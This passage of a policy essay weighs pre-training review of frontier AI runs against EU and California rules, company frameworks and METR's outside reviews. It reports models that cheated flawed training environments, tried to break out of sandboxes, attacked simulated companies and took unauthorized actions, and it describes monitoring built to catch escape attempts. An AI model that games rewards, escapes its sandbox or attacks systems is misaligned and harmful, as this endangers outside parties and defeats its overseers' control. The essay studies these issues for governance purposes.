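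By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments (the tasks and scoring rules used in reinforcement learning) faster than it could check them. In April it stopped changing them for about a month while it rebuilt its review process. Staff found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use, including broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. They had to fix and recertify the flawed environments before using them in another run.

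Anthropic also tested whether flawed environments matter by training a model on 80 environments that models could cheat in, then putting it through simulated security tests. The model tried to break out of its sandbox, the isolated computer system it was supposed to stay in, and attacked simulated outside companies. An earlier copy of the model, without the extra training, behaved much better.

The company was studying its own product, and it used 80 bad environments at once, far more than an ordinary run should contain. But the study has the comparison that studies of grant review lack. If the result holds in normal training, a reviewer who removes bad environments changes how the finished model behaves, which is a design change.

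Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some RL training that summer, after the security incidents. Anthropic suspended its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks while it built a system to detect escape attempts, and had resumed most of this training by the end of August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company stopped RL training on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned RL run for longer. OpenAI used the time to isolate its training computers better, extend its monitoring and test its safeguards on smaller runs. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August under the new requirements.

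The pause was probably useful. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI credits the improvement to several long-running projects, including changes to pretraining and more careful grading in reinforcement learning, so it's hard to say how much the pause contributed.

In all of these cases, the company decided what to stop and when to restart. No government or other outsider is publicly known to have stopped a frontier run. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that both companies were slowing some work, "but neither is stopping". The companies don't say how many runs they reviewed and left unchanged, so nobody can calculate *c*, the share of reviewed projects whose design changes.

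### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic also made a better-known decision to limit the release of Mythos Preview. The finished model could find large numbers of serious software flaws automatically, and in April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, for use in securing their software.

Unlike the February rollback, which had changed what the model learned, the April decision changed only who could use it. That decision may have been very valuable to people whose software the model helped to repair, but Mythos Preview could attack software as well as before, and anyone who stole it would have had all of its abilities. In June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against misuse. By September OpenAI had a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. OpenAI also released its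 model in phases, starting with businesses, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares this step to Anthropic's.

A restricted release therefore delays a technology, much as the limits on stem cell funding did, but has little effect on which technologies exist a year later.

### What laws and company policies require

The EU's AI Act is the closest thing to a legal gate on training. It has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it initially identifies by whether their training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) said that only a handful of companies made such models at the time.

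Under Article 52, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies reserve computing well in advance, so they can know they will pass it before training ends, according to one of the Act's recitals, republished by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The notice can therefore arrive before the model exists, but the company doesn't need the Commission's approval to continue the run.

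The Act also requires companies to assess and reduce the risks of these models. A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, explains how they can comply. Companies that sign it promise to test a model at set points during development and to continue only if they judge the risks acceptable. On paper this is a stage gate, but the company itself decides whether to continue. Signatories also send the Commission a report on the model by the time they put it on the market.

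The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its yearly worldwide turnover. That autumn the AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for these models, sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about their security incidents. The documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient in the office's view, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a Euronews report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that in early December the Commission was still assessing the replies and was preparing formal investigations.

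It is unclear whether the EU AI Act covers the two companies' incidents, which happened during testing. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from a privacy professionals' association, explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers doubted in October that the Act applied to the incidents. Stanciuc, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, gives the opposing view that they could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

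Both readings have awkward consequences. If the exemption covers all work before release, a company could train a dangerous model and use it internally for a year without breaking these rules. Requiring companies to notify the Commission of a model before it is finished also makes little sense if the law doesn't cover unfinished models. The first formal case may settle the question.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new model by the time they release it, report serious incidents to the state, and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. New York passed a similar law that is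 due to take effect in January 2027, and neither law requires a company to get permission before training a model.

What the frameworks contain therefore matters, and the companies write them. Anthropic used to promise to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures. Shapero (2026) reports in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* that the company dropped this promise in February 2026. Anthropic argued that if one careful company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, also complains that the separate framework it uses for legal compliance contains nothing binding about internal use. Mowshowitz (2026) describes the dispute in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* and reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both decisions as necessary for flexibility.

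OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards during development once a model reaches a "Critical" level of ability. Astra was the first model to reach that level. The requirement is one of the few rules that apply while a model is still in training, but OpenAI decides when a model has reached the level and whether the safeguards are good enough.

| | Before training | During training | Before use or release |
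|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice, if the company knows the run will pass the threshold | Notice within two weeks of passing it | Risk assessment; the Commission can restrict sale |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Written safety framework | Tests at set points | Report to the Commission |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety framework | Reports of serious incidents | Public report on each model; summaries of risks from internal use |
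| OpenAI's framework | No approval from outside | Stronger safeguards at the Critical level | Safeguards OpenAI judges sufficient |
| Anthropic's policy | No approval from outside | No pledge to halt since February 2026 | Internal review before staff use a model; regular risk reports |

### What outside reviewers could establish

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has examined Anthropic's work more closely than most outsiders have. Its reviews show that an expert reviewer can learn a lot about a frontier model, even after training.

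In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they based this mainly on the limits of the models' abilities and had less confidence in the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

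METR's team based its review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, much as an IRB works from a written protocol. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the review, but it made no redactions.

METR had much better access for a second review, published in November, which covered the risk of AI speeding up research, including research on AI itself. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic had concluded that they hadn't, though with less confidence than before.

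Readers can't easily check METR's reasoning. In the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still tell readers that the redactions existed and which conclusions depended on them. The EU told the public less than this about its lie detector.

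In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the critic SE Gyges argues that none of this amounts to oversight, because METR has no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw and some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. He is right about the authority, so METR's reviews aren't a gate. But preparing for them has had one concrete effect, which was to help expose a security incident that Anthropic had missed. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents. While gathering more transcripts to share with METR in August, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

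### Do the findings from other gates apply?

The review of dangerous pathogens depended on funding staff recognising and referring risky proposals, and they referred four in seven years. A computing threshold leaves much less to judgement in deciding which AI training runs need review. Companies know how much computing they have reserved, and it's hard to hide a data centre full of GPUs. A gate based on computing could therefore reach nearly all of the largest runs.

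The rule's weakness is that it relies on computing, which measures the size of a training run, and size is only loosely related to danger. A small model trained on virus genomes could be more dangerous than a big one that writes advertisements. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing. If the rule used abilities instead, someone would have to judge them, and people can disagree about those judgments, as METR and Anthropic did over the early-warning threshold.

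Reviewers of pathogen research had to decide what an experiment was "reasonably anticipated" to produce. Predicting the result of an AI training run is at least as hard. Developers can use smaller runs to forecast a large model's average performance, but its specific abilities are harder to predict. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its analysis that abilities "might change suddenly with scale."

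A reviewer reading a plan before training would know far less about a model's abilities than someone testing the finished model, and even those tests may not show how capable it is. In June METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5 but could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities because the tasks were not difficult enough.

But a reviewer can approve conditions for stopping without predicting the result. NIH told coronavirus researchers to stop if an altered virus grew much faster than the original. An AI reviewer could require a company to stop training at a checkpoint if the model passed a hacking test. The company would need to agree on the test before training, because it might resist stopping once it had a valuable model.

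Releasing computing power in stages is the analogy that fits best, because a training run has a natural break at every checkpoint. OpenAI used such a break when it held back its largest RL run until smaller runs had provided more evidence.

A training run can be paused without losing its progress, whereas delay led the SPICE project to cancel its balloon test. The expense of a pause comes from idle equipment. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU per hour, leaving 100,000 GPUs idle costs $4.8 million a day, or about $67 million over two weeks. The cost would be lower if the company used the chips for other work during the pause.

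The EU rarely found out whether researchers followed its ethics requirements. AI training runs, by contrast, leave detailed records that software can read as they appear. OpenAI now monitors all RL training and evaluations in which models at or above a certain level use tools. If the system raises a top-priority alert and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. No ethics committee has had a comparable system, but it is expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored.

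People still have to act on the warnings. Anthropic admits that its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false alarms, which let flawed environments stay in use. The January incident went undiscovered for about seven months. A company that checks its own conditions has the same conflict of interest that EcoHealth Alliance had in Wuhan.

ARIA's chief executive must publish his reasons for approving a climate experiment. Frontier AI companies also publish long reports, but they choose what to reveal and when. In mid-August, Anthropic argued that its guardrails made a pause like OpenAI's unnecessary. Two weeks later, it disclosed that it too had paused some training and testing (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

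Secrecy is a harder problem here than in ARIA's programme, because a detailed account of how a company trained a model could help a rival build one. Government inspectors could read the confidential parts and publish only their decision and the reasons for it. The public would have to trust the inspectors, much as it already trusts bank inspectors.

Unlike IVF clinics, AI companies don't need to replace public money, so a public funder's refusal wouldn't slow them down.

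A law requiring review of training runs above a set amount of computing would apply to everyone in the country who trains at that scale. Developers could avoid review only by training abroad or using less computing. Runs this large need chips, power and people that few countries have, so the work would probably move more slowly than stem cell research did. It could still move if one country's approvals took years.

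### Should governments approve runs before they start?

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license AI projects above a certain level of capability. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to have a safety plan and a shutdown method in place before training began. The governor vetoed it. After the 2026 incidents, members of Congress were preparing an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to a news report on Rep. Ted Lieu's website (2026).

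Supporters of approval before training can now point to harm that happened before release. A rule that applies only when a company sells a model can't stop the model from hacking someone during a test. Approval before training would also come when problems are easier to fix. Replacing a badly designed training environment at that stage takes some staff time, but Anthropic lost three days of a frontier run by replacing one after training had started, and would have lost more if nobody had noticed until later.

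The companies' own arguments also support a common rule. Anthropic gave up its promise to halt because it expected less careful rivals to carry on. If those rivals are the real obstacle, a law binding all the companies would remove it, at least within one country. Anthropic has called for the industry to adopt "a lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", and an approval requirement could provide one. The rule would also need to cover only a few companies.

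The most serious objection to reviewing training runs is that reviewers may not be able to predict which ones are dangerous, in which case they will either approve everything or delay everything. They could avoid some of this by reviewing what they can inspect before training, such as the security of the computers, the quality of the training environments, and the test results that would make the company stop. An inspector would not have needed to know anything about the future model's abilities to discover that more than a tenth of Anthropic's environments had faults.

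Delay is a problem because AI develops quickly. The new review body for pathogen research has 90 days to make a recommendation. That is longer than Anthropic took to go from announcing Mythos Preview in April to releasing its successor by early June. But a short delay need not seriously harm a company. OpenAI released Astra 16 days after announcing its pause, and said the model was then ahead of Anthropic's best.

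A licensing body might also end up serving the companies it licenses. Most people who understand frontier training work for those companies or know people who do, as the complaints about METR illustrate. A long application would burden a new competitor more than a large company, and approval would help the large company answer critics even if the reviewers had changed nothing. Publishing the body's decisions and paying reviewers from public funds would help guard against this.

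Politicians most often object that if one country slows its companies down and another doesn't, the less careful country may build the most capable models. The strength of this objection depends on how long review delays companies and how far behind their foreign competitors are, so it applies more to slow reviews than to fast ones. The objection is also weaker if review prevents companies from losing control of their models, since a country gains little by being the first to build a model that its developer can't control.

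Finally, some risks arise only when a model is used. The same model can be fairly safe when it answers questions and dangerous when a customer gives it tools and passwords and lets it work unsupervised for a week. No review before training could foresee every such use, so a government that required this review would still need rules for releasing models and for the businesses that use them. These limits are not a reason to ignore harms that happen earlier.

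### Public money compared with computing

We can use the formula from the beginning, *r* × *c* × (1 − *d*), to compare a gate on public money with a gate on large-scale computing. The figures here are invented. Suppose organisations plan 100 very large training runs, and only 2 need public money.

| | Gate on public money | Gate on computing |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs reviewed (*r*) | 0.02 | 0.9 |
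| Share of those changed (*c*) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Share of changes later undone (*d*) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Runs that end differently, out of 100 | 0.8 | 9 |

The example's assumptions favor the public funder. Its reviewers change half of the runs they see, and most of those changes last. The computing reviewers change only a fifth of the runs they see, and companies undo half of those changes by ignoring them or moving the work abroad. Computing review still affects about eleven times as many runs. Even perfect reviewers at the public funder could change only 2 of the 100 runs, because they would never see the rest.

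With the other figures in this example unchanged, the gate on computing would do worse than the funder only if companies undid about 96% of its changes or reviewers changed fewer than 2% of the runs they saw.

Companies might also shrink their runs to stay below the threshold. If 30 of the 90 reviewed runs did this, *r* would fall to 0.6 and the result to 6 runs. The formula would not count those 30 runs as changed, even though they were. Whether shrinking them made anyone safer would depend on whether the smaller models were less capable or the companies had just found more efficient ways to train them.

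Some runs would also matter far more than others. Suppose that only 5 of the 100 would produce a seriously dangerous model, and that reviewers can't tell which. If their 9 lasting changes fall at random, they have about a 38% chance of affecting at least one of the dangerous runs. Reviewers who waited for test results from a checkpoint could better choose which runs to change, but they would have to let all the runs start.
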